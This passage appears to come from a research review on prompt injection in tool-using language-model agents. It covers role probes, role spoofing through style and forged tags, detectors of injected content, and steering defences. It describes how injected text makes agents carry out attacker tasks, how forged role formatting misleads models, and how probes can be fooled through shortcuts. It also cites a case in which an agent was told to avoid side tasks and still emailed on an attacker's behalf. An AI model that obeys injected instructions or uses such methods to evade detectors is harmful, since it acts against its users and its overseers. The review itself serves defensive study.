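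Gupta and Tembey partly replicated the result of Ye and colleagues on two other models. They trained role probes on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B and used the system score of the untrusted text to tell attacks from harmless prompts. The AUROC was 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for failed ones on Qwen, and 0.802 and 0.757 on Gemma. The score therefore detected successful attacks better than failed ones on both models, in line with Ye and colleagues, although the gap on Gemma is small. Gupta and Tembey measured the system score rather than the user score, and they put the untrusted text inside the user message, under a heading that marked it as external, without a tool tag. They had also replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that worked.

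### Position and the system score

Position was the dominant cue for system text. Ye and colleagues stripped the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at the hundredth token. The probe gave untagged text at the start a system score close to 100%, and the score fell almost steadily from there. The real system prompt scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. The probe could not have learned to rely on position from its training data, because every role occupied the same positions there.

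This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models gave priority to whatever was nearest the start of the prompt. It may also explain some failures of the instruction hierarchy. On 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions from Geng and colleagues' tests, the ratio of system score to user score predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction with an AUROC of 0.74. The number of tokens gave 0.59, and a control with shuffled labels gave 0.52. However, the position experiment covered only one model, which normally receives its system prompt at the start, so a system tag in the middle of shuffled chat is an unusual input for it.

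The system tag does affect the same model's behavior. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gpt-oss-20b followed the first of two conflicting instructions about 20 percentage points more often when that instruction was in the system message than when both were in the user message. The order was the same in both cases, so position cannot explain the difference.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these factors separately in 14 open models, keeping the text of the instructions fixed. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the models followed the first in 72–95% of the replies that followed either one. When each line had its own message, that fell to 23–63%. Coming first therefore helps mainly within a message, and since tags mark where messages begin and end, the models must be using them to some extent. When a policy placed first in the system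 message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model usually followed the later lines, but the gpt-oss models usually followed the policy when they acted at all.

Role tags also matter outside conflicts. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) changed only the role tag on a passage and found that this affected whether models explicitly flagged an error in it.

### One feature or overlapping projections

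Ye and colleagues conclude from the unchanged scores that "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" map to the same internal feature in models. A footnote weakens this to the same feature "up to overlapping linear projections". The qualification matters because a linear probe reduces thousands of numbers to a few scores, so quite different activations can get the same score.

In an invented example with two roles and two dimensions, a user tag moves the activation of neutral text to (1, 0) and a tool tag moves it to (−1, 0). A probe trained on these cases needs only the first coordinate, and with weights (2, 0) it gives a user score of 0.88 to the user-tagged text and 0.12 to the tool-tagged text. Writing in a user's style adds (2, 4) to the activation, whatever the tag.

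| Text | Activation | Role probe's user score | First number minus half the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, user tag | (1, 0) | 0.88 | 1 |
| Neutral, tool tag | (−1, 0) | 0.12 | −1 |
| User style, user tag | (3, 4) | 0.998 | 1 |
| User style, tool tag | (1, 4) | 0.88 | −1 |

The role probe gives user-style text in tool tags the same score as neutral text in user tags, much as it did on gpt-oss-20b. But the two activations are far apart, and the combination in the last column recovers the tag perfectly in all four cases. Training on neutral text could not have found that combination, because nothing in the training data varied along the style direction. The results of Ye and colleagues are therefore compatible with a model that encodes the tag cleanly in a form their probe does not detect. A direct test would be to train a second probe to tell user tags from tool tags on text that is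 all in the same conversational style, then check it on other styles.

Accurate probes can also find very different directions for the same property. *How Language Models Choose Sides* used three standard methods to find a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that predicts whether the model will follow the system or the user when their instructions conflict. Their best balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on the two outcomes, were 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97. But the average cosines between pairs of directions were low, at 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. A classifier given the type of conflict, the phrasing styles and which side had which instruction, but no activations, reached 0.80.

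Evidence from gpt-oss-20b suggests that role and writing style partly overlap inside the model. Mogford found that about 95% of the difference between imitated and rewritten attack texts lay outside the directions that the role probe uses. A large remainder is expected, because rewording a text changes much besides its apparent role, and the other 5% is still far more than a handful of random directions would capture. Mogford's scores for styled text also varied by layer, at around 87% in layer 8 and around 67% in layer 12, the layer that Ye and colleagues used. Ye agrees that the probe directions measure a role feature downstream and are not the cause itself.

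### Newer models and imitated formatting

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested newer models by asking whether the message containing a given snippet was a tool result. In one set of conversations, the researchers merged several real messages into one, so the snippet's style pointed to the wrong role. In another, they filled every message with random web text, so style gave no clue, and added ordinary text imitating the formatting of role tags. Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never made mistakes on the first set but did on the second, while GPT-5.4 was misled more often by style. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they do not support a firm ranking, but style is evidently not the only cue that can be forged.

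Imitating both cues at once also works on agents. Edelman and colleagues compared how often six commercial models carried out a task when it was injected through a tool and when the real user asked for it. This comparison accounts for tasks that a model would refuse from anyone. The injected rate was between 63% and 104% of the user rate, with GPT-5.4 at 96% and Claude Opus 5 at 104%. However, the attacker in this setup could insert text without the filtering that some tools apply.

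Ordinary training does little to make a model rely on the real tag. In normal conversations, the style, visible formatting and special tokens all indicate the same role, so a model can predict correctly using any of them. Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations. After training on clean, tagged data, it identified the previous speaker mostly from the content. After further training on messages with misleading content, it switched to role labels, but it treated imitated labels like real ones. They also proved that a transformer of this size can follow the real tags alone, so the error comes from the training data rather than a limit of the network.

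Fine-tuning a full-sized model had a similar result. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-27B answered every question wrongly, both when the writing style was misleading and when the text imitated Qwen's own tags. Training on misleading style raised its accuracy to 100% on new examples of that kind but left it at 0% on imitated tags. Training on imitated tags improved accuracy only on imitated tags.

Edelman and colleagues also rebuilt Ye and colleagues' role probes on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, trying more than 100 configurations for each model. Even the best were worse at identifying successful injections than probes trained on whole conversations of random tokens. Random tokens have no style, so the probes trained on them could learn only from the tags and the order of turns. These probes also classified injected passages inside tool messages as something other than tool output, and so did the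 models when asked directly who had sent the passages. The central observation therefore holds on two more models and with a different probe, for attacks that ranged from imitating only the style to fully imitating the formatting.

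## Detecting instructions that came from outside

The email agent's developers may be able to protect it just by detecting that the email contains an order, without knowing which role the model assigns to the supplier's sentence. Researchers have trained probes for this simpler task since 2024, and the probes score much better than the role experiments would suggest. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) notes that Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs across many of its products.

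### Comparing activations before and after a document

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built a detector called TaskTracker. They recorded the last token's activation after the model had read only the user's request, and again after it had also read a document. A linear classifier received the difference:

Δ = h(request + document) − h(request)

The classifier was trained on Wikipedia paragraphs, some with an added task. The added tasks in training were harmless, such as trivia questions, while those in the test included malicious requests, coding tasks and jailbreaks. At the best layer, the AUROC was at least 0.99 on all six models.

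A classifier could get such scores by reacting to any question in a document. To test this, Abdelnabi and colleagues put the same questions, followed by their answers, into clean documents as ordinary prose, and compared these with documents that told the model to answer the questions. On Phi-3 3.8B, the AUROC for separating the two kinds of document was 0.577 at layer 7 and 0.997 at layer 23. The later layers distinguish an instruction to answer a question from a question that is just part of the text, although every instruction began with the same lead-in, which may have made the task easier.

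The signal also depended on what the user had said. In one test, Mixtral 8x7B summarised chat logs full of requests. A nonlinear version of the detector measured an average distance of 1.15 between the two activations when the prompt only described the text as a conversation. When the prompt stressed that the model should ignore any instructions in the text, the distance fell to 0.54, about the same as for clean documents. The signal therefore seems sensitive to authority and not just to wording. But the distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the injected task. Abdelnabi and colleagues left open whether the activations reflect the meaning of a task or shallower features, such as a change in sentence structure.

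### Exposure in tool-using agents

An agent may read many tool results before it reaches an injection. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office applications. Combining the four applications with six attack templates and four system prompts gave 92 usable settings and about 61,000 runs for each of seven models. An eighth model, Kimi-K3, had a smaller set.

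Each time the agent was about to write, they recorded the residual stream at the end of the tokens that open its reply. They labelled the moment positive if the latest tool result contained an injection, whatever the agent did next. For the email agent, the moment after it opens the supplier's email is positive. The moment after a later calendar lookup is negative, even though the email is still in the sequence. Labelling compliance instead of exposure would have left almost no positive cases for GLM-5.2, which carried out only 0.4% of the injections it encountered.

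Dong and colleagues trained the probes on eight settings. In the strictest test, they used 16 other settings, each with a new application, attack template and system prompt. The AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across the eight models, while random directions averaged 0.46–0.59. Scale made little difference. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, had the highest score, and the paper lists Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion, at 0.977 in the main text and 0.960 in an appendix. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each model's layer by its score on the test settings.

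Probes for other labels scored lower on Qwen3-8B, where exposure had reached 0.976. Probes for an injection anywhere earlier in the conversation scored 0.874–0.932 on the held-out sets, and probes for eventual attack success scored 0.825–0.891. The activations therefore carry more information about what has just arrived than about whether the attack will succeed.

The signal does not require chat training. Dong and colleagues fed the same conversations to the base versions of two Qwen models, as plain text without special role tokens, and the probes still reached 0.964 and 0.945. In another test, Qwen3-8B processed conversations that other models had produced, and its probe did about as well as each model's own. The probe must therefore be detecting something in the text rather than a state peculiar to the agent under attack.

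Two further tests used attacks adapted to the target. In one, a language model rewrote injections until they worked, and the probe's AUROC on the successful runs was 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B. In the other, each injection ended with an instruction to the model not to encode its exposure, and the AUROC was 1.000 and 0.956, respectively. Neither attack was optimised against the probe, and the added instruction may well make the text easier to detect because it mentions injection.

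### Noticing an injection without resisting it

Qwen3-8B followed 47.2% of the attacks in the hardest settings, even though a probe could detect the injections from its activations almost perfectly. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. They had GPT-5.4 classify 634 turns in which the probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 30.9% of them, Qwen did not consider any risk in its written reasoning. In 47.0%, it recognised a risk but did not defend itself successfully. In the remaining 22.1%, it made a defensive judgment and acted safely.

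The 47.0% look more like disobedience than misperception, since the model wrote down the problem and went ahead anyway. The 30.9% could be either. The probe detected an injection in those turns, but that does not show whether the model represented the order as coming from the user.

Their defence tries to make the agent act on the probe's signal. When the probe's score exceeds 0.5, the software starts the agent's reasoning with a short passage stating that the agent has just seen untrusted content and must return to the user's task. The software keeps the passage in use for the next three turns. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the attack success rate and the second is the share of ordinary tasks completed when there is no attack.

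| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% / 65.6% | 34.6% / 92.4% | 44.0% / 70.6% |
| Reminder after every tool result | 18.2% / 68.0% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 15.0% / 66.3% |
| Reasoning passage at every turn | 3.6% / 54.3% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 7.0% / 56.0% |
| Reasoning passage when the probe fires | 2.9% / 69.1% | 0.0% / 89.7% | 7.0% / 66.8% |

The probe contributed little to the fall from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. Inserting the passage at every turn had the same effect, and a plain reminder did almost as well. But on all three models, the agent completed more ordinary tasks when the passage appeared only after the probe raised an alarm than when it appeared at every turn.

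Dong and colleagues found that in 108 of 4,260 defended runs of Qwen3-8B, across five probe thresholds, the agent received the passage and still acted unsafely. In one of these runs, the user had asked for a French restaurant in Paris that opens on Sundays. The agent's reasoning began with the rule against side tasks. It found a restaurant, then sent an email that served the injected task.

### What the probe score corresponds to

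A high AUROC does not reveal what the probe has picked up. Dong and colleagues wrote 128 candidate explanations, including 32 unrelated controls, and turned each into a choice between a statement and its denial. They placed the choice at the start of the model's reasoning and read the probability of each answer, averaging over both orders. Each explanation then received the score

B = √(α · γ), with γ = max(0, 2G − 1)

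where α is the size of the rank correlation between the model's answers and the probe's scores, and G is the AUROC with which the answers alone predict exposure. On Qwen3-8B, the best explanation was that a tool output contains a directive about how to respond. It had α = 0.421 and G = 0.947, so γ = 0.894 and B = 0.613.

The same explanation ranked first on Qwen3.5-27B. On gpt-oss-20b, the top explanation was that a tool result appears to contain malicious instructions. On Gemma-4-31B and GLM-5.2, it was that injected instructions may be influencing the planned response. On Kimi-K3, it was that the model is about to follow embedded instructions instead of the user's task. The last three models also had the lowest attack success rates, but this is weak evidence for a link because there are only three of them and they differ in many other ways.

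The plain statement that a prompt-injection risk is present never ranked first. It ranked 87th on Gemma, but that rank exaggerates the difference between models, because its score there was 0.464, higher than the 0.405 that placed it third on gpt-oss-20b. The best explanation on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of 0.42, which leaves much of the probe's score unexplained. Dong and colleagues present the profiles as associations, not as causes of the models' behavior.

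### Shortcuts in the data

An injection can change a text in ways unrelated to its meaning, for example by making it longer, and a probe may learn to detect those changes instead of the meaning. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested a model that operates websites from screenshots, using 80 recorded tasks. Their probe distinguished clean screenshots from ones with a malicious banner with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's words with gibberish in the same position, font and colour. The probe distinguished these screenshots from clean ones equally well (0.998), but it did no better than chance at distinguishing malicious banners from gibberish ones (0.489).

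Harmless commands in the banner gave a less clear result. The probe ranked malicious banners above them with an AUROC of 0.718, so it may have learned something about content as well. The study is too small to show how much, with 20 test tasks and five harmless commands. For injections in the text of a page, four simple numbers such as prompt length gave an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.705 and 0.771 for the probe. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that one of those numbers, the difference in length from the clean copy, is zero for every clean case by construction.

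Dong and colleagues replied that the problem shrinks with more data. As they enlarged the training set for Qwen3-8B, the gap between the training score and the score on new settings narrowed, which they took as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts. A probe trained on AgentDojo also scored 0.965 on examples from two other benchmarks.

That reply covers only shortcuts that fail on the test data. In AgentDojo, injections appear at predictable points and usually lengthen the tool result, in both training and test settings. Kale and Vishwanath rebuilt Dong and colleagues' probes on six models and compared them with a classifier that used only seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation and three for text lengths. On applications absent from training, the classifier scored 0.91–0.96 and the probes scored 0.97–0.99.

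They then tested what the probes flag when position and formatting no longer distinguish injections from harmless text. For each attack, they used three harmless cases: the same moment from a run without the injection, a harmless notice in the attack's formatting, and an everyday instruction meant for people, such as a reminder to take a laptop to a workshop, in place of the injection. Finally, they retrained the probes, adding the first two kinds of harmless case as negative examples and attacks stripped of their formatting as positive ones. The table gives the median share of cases flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

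| Test case | Standard probe | Retrained probe | Retrained probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without its formatting | 98% | 96% | 58% |
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human | 90% | 33% | 15% |

The standard probe had learned something about injections, since it ranked attacks above the same moments without them with an AUROC of 0.87. Retraining raised this to 0.98, or 0.92 in new applications. The false alarms also matter less under a stricter threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold so that 1% of a new application's normal tool outputs raised an alarm, the standard probe caught 87% of the successful attacks and the retrained one caught 74%. The standard probe might therefore work well for a developer, but its near-perfect AUROC is poor evidence about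 what the model represents.

Detecting attacks on AgentDojo may not require activations. A classifier that counted words and word pairs in the latest tool output, trained on the same improved data, separated attacks from clean moments with an AUROC of 0.99. AgentDojo reuses the attackers' account details, so some of this performance may come from memorised strings. The probe did better in new applications, where, with a threshold carried over from the old ones, it caught 82% of successful attacks and the word counter caught 38%.

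### Two labels, two kinds of probe

The probes learned from different labels, so these detection scores don't necessarily conflict with the finding that style overrides role tags. The scores are surprising given that finding, because if a model represents user-style text in a tool message as user text, it is not obvious how a probe could detect an injection there so reliably.

| Study | What the label marks | Data | Result |
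|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | The document contains an added task | Paragraphs with and without one | AUROC of at least 0.99 |
| Dong and colleagues | The latest tool result contains an injection | Agent runs under attack | AUROC of 0.934–0.979 |
| Kale and Vishwanath, retrained | The same | The same kind of runs, plus matched harmless cases | AUROC of 0.98, or 0.92 in new applications |
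| Ye and colleagues | The role tag around the text | Identical web text in every tag | User-style text in tool tags scores 76–88% as user text |

Unlike Ye and colleagues, who changed only the tag, the detection studies changed the text and kept the channel the same. The software already identifies the supplier's email as external, so a detector only has to recognise a command that does not belong there. It can do this without any representation of who wrote the command. In TaskTracker, the source is also known in advance, because the first reading is taken before the document arrives and any later change must come from the document.

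Role probes score the tokens of the passage itself, whereas exposure probes read a single position just before the agent replies. The tokens of the deletion order could therefore resemble user text while the activations at that later position encode that the email contained something odd. User-style text in a tool result is unusual, so role confusion might even make an injection easier to detect.

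The harmless notices of Kale and Vishwanath show how much the role and exposure labels can differ. The notice sits in a block signed with the user's name, so a role probe might well score it as user text, but an exposure probe should not flag it. An exposure probe should flag a plain-text attack, even though the attack is not written to look like anyone else's text. Their retraining therefore pushed the probe away from using some of the cues that cause a model to mistake one role for another.

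Results from Gupta and Tembey fit this account. On their Qwen model, a probe for the presence of an injection worked better on failed attacks, while the system score from a role probe worked better on successful ones. The harmless prompts in the role comparison used the same template as the attacks, so the template alone cannot explain the difference, though Gupta and Tembey call that test exploratory. The pattern may not be general, since Kale and Vishwanath's retrained probes, tested on new AgentDojo applications, detected successful attacks at least as well as ones the agent ignored on all six models.

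In the AgentDojo studies, the user's tasks and the attacker's tasks came from separate lists, so the probes were never tested on the same command from two sources. Such a test for the email agent would put the deletion order in the employee's message in some runs and in the supplier's email in others, with other text and positions matched. A probe that flagged the order in both places would be detecting the command, while one that flagged it only in the supplier's email would also be detecting its source.

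## Steering a model's perception of who is speaking

Causal separation requires that changing how the model represents a text's source changes whether the email agent obeys the text. Researchers have tried this by steering, and the results depend heavily on how they chose the steering direction.

### A replication without a verdict

Mogford and Ye's group agree that attack texts written in the model's reasoning style get high reasoning scores and succeed more often. Ye and colleagues conclude that these attacks succeed because the model mistakes the text's role. Mogford objected that the style might make attacks succeed in some other way and raise the score only as a side effect.

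Mogford kept the text fixed and steered gpt-oss-20b along the probe's reasoning direction. The test used 16 harmful requests, each with a reasoning-style attack text and a plain rewrite of it, and a language model judged the outputs. Steering hardly changed the attacks' success rate. At a reasoning score of about 0.93, the rewrites still succeeded only 25% of the time and the originals 75%.

This flat result is weak evidence against Ye and colleagues unless the same setup can change compliance along some direction. To test that, Mogford built a direction from the average activation of successful attacks minus the average of refused ones. Pushing the rewrites towards success lowered their success rate from 25% to 19%, the opposite of the intended effect, and pushing the originals towards refusal lowered theirs from 75% to 62%. These are changes of one and two prompts out of 16. Mogford had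 not shown that the steering could change the outcome, and withdrew the claim that perceived role did not affect compliance.

Activation patching had a larger effect. Mogford copied the activations of the whole attack text from the rewrite's run into the original's run at layers 8, 12 and 16, and the attack success rate fell from 75% to 25%. The part of this change along the role probe's directions was too small to have an effect alone, so Mogford amplified it and compared it with an equally amplified random subspace. The two suppressed attacks about equally (p = 0.6). A random change as large as the full patch worked as well as the patch itself (p = 1.0).

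With so few prompts, only a very large difference could have shown up. For an exact paired test to give p < 0.05, one patch would have had to stop at least six attacks that the other let through, and let through none that the other stopped. The patch also ran in the easier direction, since almost any disturbance can break a jailbreak but few will make a model comply with a request it had refused. Copying the original's activations into the rewrite's run would have been a stricter test.

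### The instrumental-variable reply

Ye replied under Mogford's post that early steering results looked good but had not proved robust. The causal claim rests instead on something close to an instrumental variable, which economists use when they cannot control the cause they study. For example, researchers who cannot make people exercise can give a random half of them free gym passes. If the passes affect health only through exercise, any difference in health between the halves must come from exercise.

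In the web-page experiment, the frames around the upload command are the passes, the role that the model perceives is the exercise, and the upload is the health outcome. Ye's argument has five steps:

1. The command is the same in every attempt and only the frame varies, so the command's content cannot explain the differences.
2. The command's user score, which stands in for the perceived role, correlates with success.
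3. Either the perceived role causes success, or success causes the perceived role, or something else causes both.
4. Success cannot cause the score, because the model had not yet generated anything when the researchers measured it.
5. Anything else that caused both would have to vary with the real role tags when content is fixed, respond to false claims that the text is the user's, and influence compliance. Anything realistic that does all three is the role itself or a component of it.

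The last step is the weak one. The frames also differ in how much they set the command apart from the page, which might affect compliance directly, regardless of what the probe learned from real tags. If that effect is stronger in the frames that also raise the score, it would spoil the analysis, just as a gym pass that came with a free medical check-up would spoil the exercise study.

The paper contains a partial test. If frames worked only through the perceived role, and the user score measured that role exactly, the role a frame declares would add nothing once the score was known. In the regression by Ye and colleagues, it does add something. Relative to frames that declare the assistant role, user-declaring frames have a coefficient of +0.84 (p = 0.025) and tool-declaring frames one of −0.64 (p = 0.043). With the intercept of −2.16 and the user-score coefficient of 6.01, the predicted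 success rate at a user score of 0.3 is

user-declaring: 1 / (1 + e^−(−2.16 + 1.80 + 0.84)) ≈ 0.62

tool-declaring: 1 / (1 + e^−(−2.16 + 1.80 − 0.64)) ≈ 0.27

Either the frames also affect compliance other than through the perceived role, or the score measures that role imperfectly and the declaration accounts for what the score misses. The regression cannot distinguish these explanations. A linear probe at one layer is certainly imperfect, so the result does not refute Ye, but the assumption the argument depends on remains unproved.

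### A vector from user and tool declarations

An experiment from July 2026 tested steering again with a different direction, using gpt-oss-20b and the same kind of web-page task. The upload command came after either a false user header or a false tool header, both in another model's format. The steering vector v was the mean activation over the command's tokens at layer 11 with the user header, minus the mean with the tool header.

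The experimenters then left the text unchanged and steered at the same layer. Adding v on pages with the tool header raised attack success steadily from near 0 to nearly 80%. Subtracting it on pages with the user header lowered attack success to nearly 0. The role probe, read three layers later, shifted as expected, and its user and tool scores each came close to 1 with a push of less than half the residual stream's norm.

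This evidence is much stronger than the replication's. The rise is hard to attribute to damage, since the agent must keep working properly to complete a multi-step upload. The text did not change, so the header's formatting could affect the outcome only through the activations.

The control was a random vector, tested in 20 runs at each strength, compared with 50 for v. Even if all 20 had failed, the 95% confidence interval would reach 16%, far below 80%. The control rules out mere disturbance as the explanation, but it does not identify what v represents.

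The command's tokens can draw on the header before them, so v contains any information from the two headers that reached those tokens. That includes the source, but also authority, because the model often obeyed the command after the user header and almost never after the tool header. A vector that represented only "carry this out" would therefore produce the same two curves, and it would also raise the user score if the directions for source and authority overlap.

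The contrast used to build a steering vector doesn't reliably predict all of the vector's effects. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* found that adding neutral instructions to harmful requests made Qwen3-1.7B refuse less often. A steering vector built without such instructions could not restore the refusals, but instruction-related vectors that had nothing to do with refusal could.

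A cleaner test would build v from neutral web text, which contains no commands, placed inside real user and tool tags, and then add v to an injected command. If the injection still succeeded more often, the perceived source would be the better explanation. Subtracting v from the employee's own request should also make the email agent less likely to carry it out.

So far, the direct evidence that perceived role causes obedience comes from one model, and the effect may not extend to others. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) steered two models along a role probe's user–tool axis. At a matched strength, this changed attack success on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3-30B. Successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b had higher user scores than blocked ones at all 12 layers examined, but on Qwen the score did not predict success. Even on gpt-oss-20b, the injected text looked more like tool text than the genuine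 record beside it in 96% of samples, so these attacks did not need the model to mistake its source for the user outright.

### System messages against user messages

Steering might also help when a model ignores a developer's instructions. Geng and colleagues had found that appeals to authority or consensus sway models more than the system and user roles do, and Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, tried to use this finding to strengthen the system message. Zeng took the average activation of Llama 3.1 8B on conflicts where a majority backed one instruction and subtracted its average on system–user conflicts to get the steering vector. Both averages used activations from the last token of the prompt at layer 12. Adding the vector should have made the model obey the system message as readily as it obeys a majority.

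In two pairs of conflicting instructions, swapping the system message's demand with the user's did not reverse the effect of steering. When the system message required fewer than five words and the user asked for at least 30, strong steering shortened the answer, as the system message required. Steering also shortened the answer after the swap, when the system message required at least 30 words. In the other pair, the system message required the word "like" at least ten times and the user wanted it less than twice. The steered answer used the word 20 times before the swap and 339 times after it, mostly in one repeated phrase.

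Zeng concluded that the vector amplifies instruction following regardless of role. The conference abstract of *Who is In Charge?* explains that the vector boosted whichever instruction the model may already have preferred, and that random directions also raised compliance. The examples are better evidence that the effect is independent of role than that the vector boosts a preferred instruction. In the first word-count example, the lightly steered model wrote the long answer the user wanted, but stronger steering worked against the model's preference for that answer. At the highest strength shown, the answer about China's capital was no longer grammatical. Steering may simply have damaged the output until it was short or repetitive, which happened to satisfy one of the instructions.

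The vector was also an unpromising choice because Zeng's probes for system–user conflicts and for social conflicts pointed in nearly unrelated directions. The two sets of prompts differed in layout too, since the social prompts put both instructions in the user message.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* had more success with the same model, raising system compliance from 0.132 to 0.530 with the average of four directions, one fitted to each conflict. The researchers counted only coherent answers, which was sensible because one setting scored 0.276 even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops. At a strength somewhat below the best one, the average reached 0.395, while the four separate directions reached only 0.11–0.26. Averaging may have helped because it keeps what the directions share and shrinks what is specific to one conflict.

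Compliance averaged 0.530 across eight cases (four conflicts, each run in both orders), but exceeded 0.65 in six of them. For lists and opening greetings, steering worked in both orders, as it should if the vector favours the system message. For JSON and verb tense, it worked in only one. The model switched to plain English when the system message asked for it (0.85) but did not switch to JSON. A vector that pushed towards one output format would produce the same result. All the directions compared were fitted to the outcome, so the experiment does not show how much a random vector of the same length would have changed compliance.

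*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* (2026) applied a similar method to injections. Across several models, attack templates and benchmarks, probes distinguished runs where the model carried out its original task from runs where it carried out the injected one. A single steering vector built on this signal significantly reduced successful injections while preserving general instruction following.

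In both studies, the probe's labels record which instruction the model followed rather than who wrote it. A vector that changes which instruction the model follows is therefore evidence of control over obedience, and only indirect evidence of control over perceived source.

### Why the best classifier can steer badly

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the direction that separated the four conflicts best raised system compliance only to 0.156, and it brought refusals and repetition with it. The mathematics of classification offers one explanation. Let δ be the difference between the two class averages and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within a class. If both classes vary in the same way and follow a normal distribution, the direction that separates them best is

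w = Σ⁻¹δ

The inverse of Σ gives little weight to dimensions that vary a lot and heavy weight to ones that hardly vary. This weighting is right for reading a signal, but the model may be using one of the high-variance dimensions.

In an invented two-dimensional example, δ = (4, 1), and the variances within each class are 16 and 0.04. Then w = (4/16, 1/0.04) = (0.25, 25), which points almost entirely along the second dimension. Suppose the first dimension is the one that later layers use to determine whose instructions the model follows.

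| Direction | Accuracy as a classifier | Shift in the first dimension from a push of length 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, δ | 70% | 3.88 |
| Best separator, w | 99.5% | 0.04 |

The better classifier has about a hundredth of the effect. Russinovich prefers differences of means for steering for this reason, and the July 2026 vector was also a difference of means. However, the result in this example would reverse if the model relied on the second dimension, so using a difference of means doesn't guarantee a larger effect.

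Overlap between directions is also not a reliable guide to how well they steer. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a probe fitted to all four conflicts together pointed in nearly the same direction as the average of the four separate probes, but it steered less well than the average. The combined probe's weights mostly reflected the conflicts with the largest differences in activation.

A direction can also reflect a decision the model has already made elsewhere. Russinovich found one that separated attacks cleanly in held-out data, but steering along it barely changed attack success (0.299, compared with 0.303 without steering). On Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes trained at the end of the system message performed near chance at other positions, with balanced accuracies of 0.47–0.53, so a vector taken from one token may mean little when added to another.

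High probe accuracy does not identify a unique direction in models that process images, video or audio, just as it does not in Llama 3.1 8B. In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell whether the model was following the user or the attacker, then trained others orthogonal to it. For every kind of input, at least two of these probes exceeded 95% accuracy.

Steering can also work when a model's answer can't be read from its activations. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered six models on simple tasks such as giving antonyms, and tried to read the answer from intermediate layers by applying the model's own output step to them. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the answer was not readable. In only three, the answer was readable but steering failed. A trained probe might have recovered more information, since an activation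 can encode a task before it encodes the word that answers it. Even so, a failure to read something from an activation is weak evidence that steering will fail.

### Steering as a defence

A steering vector can be a useful defence even if it is unclear what the vector represents, as long as attacks fail and the model can still do ordinary tasks. Lu and colleagues built such a vector from the weights of their probes. The steering results are better evidence than the probes' near-perfect accuracy, because the probes read activations after the model had been given either the user's answer or the attacker's, and could have been detecting differences between the answers. Steering the middle-layer activations in one direction made the models follow the user more and the attacker less, and steering in the opposite direction did the reverse.

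A fixed push strong enough to stop every attack also harmed the answers, so Lu and colleagues adjust its size for each token after the first:

h′ = h − αw, with α = max(0, (w·h + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

The steering step moves an activation just far enough for the probe's output, w·h + b, to fall to −τ, a typical value for a model that is following the user. An activation whose output is already below −τ does not change. The defence acts only when another probe detects an injection, and a final filter replaces suspicious answers with a refusal.

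The defence cut the share of instructions hidden in images that the model carried out from 25.1% to 0.1%. Correct answers to the user rose from 30.9% to 46.3%, close to the 49.6% on clean images. Without the filter, 4.3% of the injections succeeded, so steering accounted for most of the reduction. Every test attack used the same opening phrase and kind of task, and none was adapted to the defence. In *ICON*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also start with a probe but then correct the model's attention, which they say injections concentrate too heavily on a few places.

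Russinovich's defence has no detector for an attacker to fool. The software already knows which tokens came from a tool, and it changes all of them in the same way while the model reads the prompt:

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is a direction of length one, σ is the usual spread of activations along it, and α sets the strength. The rescaling keeps the activation's original length. For each model, Russinovich computes d as the difference in mean activation between injected instructions the model followed and ones it resisted. Before using a direction, he checks on new attacks that subtracting it lowers obedience and adding it raises obedience. On Gemma-4-31B, he could run only the first check, because every attack in the test already succeeded. The table gives results on 180 AgentDojo cases.

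| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Ordinary tasks completed, relative to undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

Only the gpt-oss-20b version of d includes some of the role axis. On the other four models, d comes entirely from the contrast between obeyed and resisted instructions. The software supplies the source, so the model does not have to recognise it. The protection does not cover a supplier's email that the employee pastes into the chat, because the software treats it as user text and leaves it unchanged.

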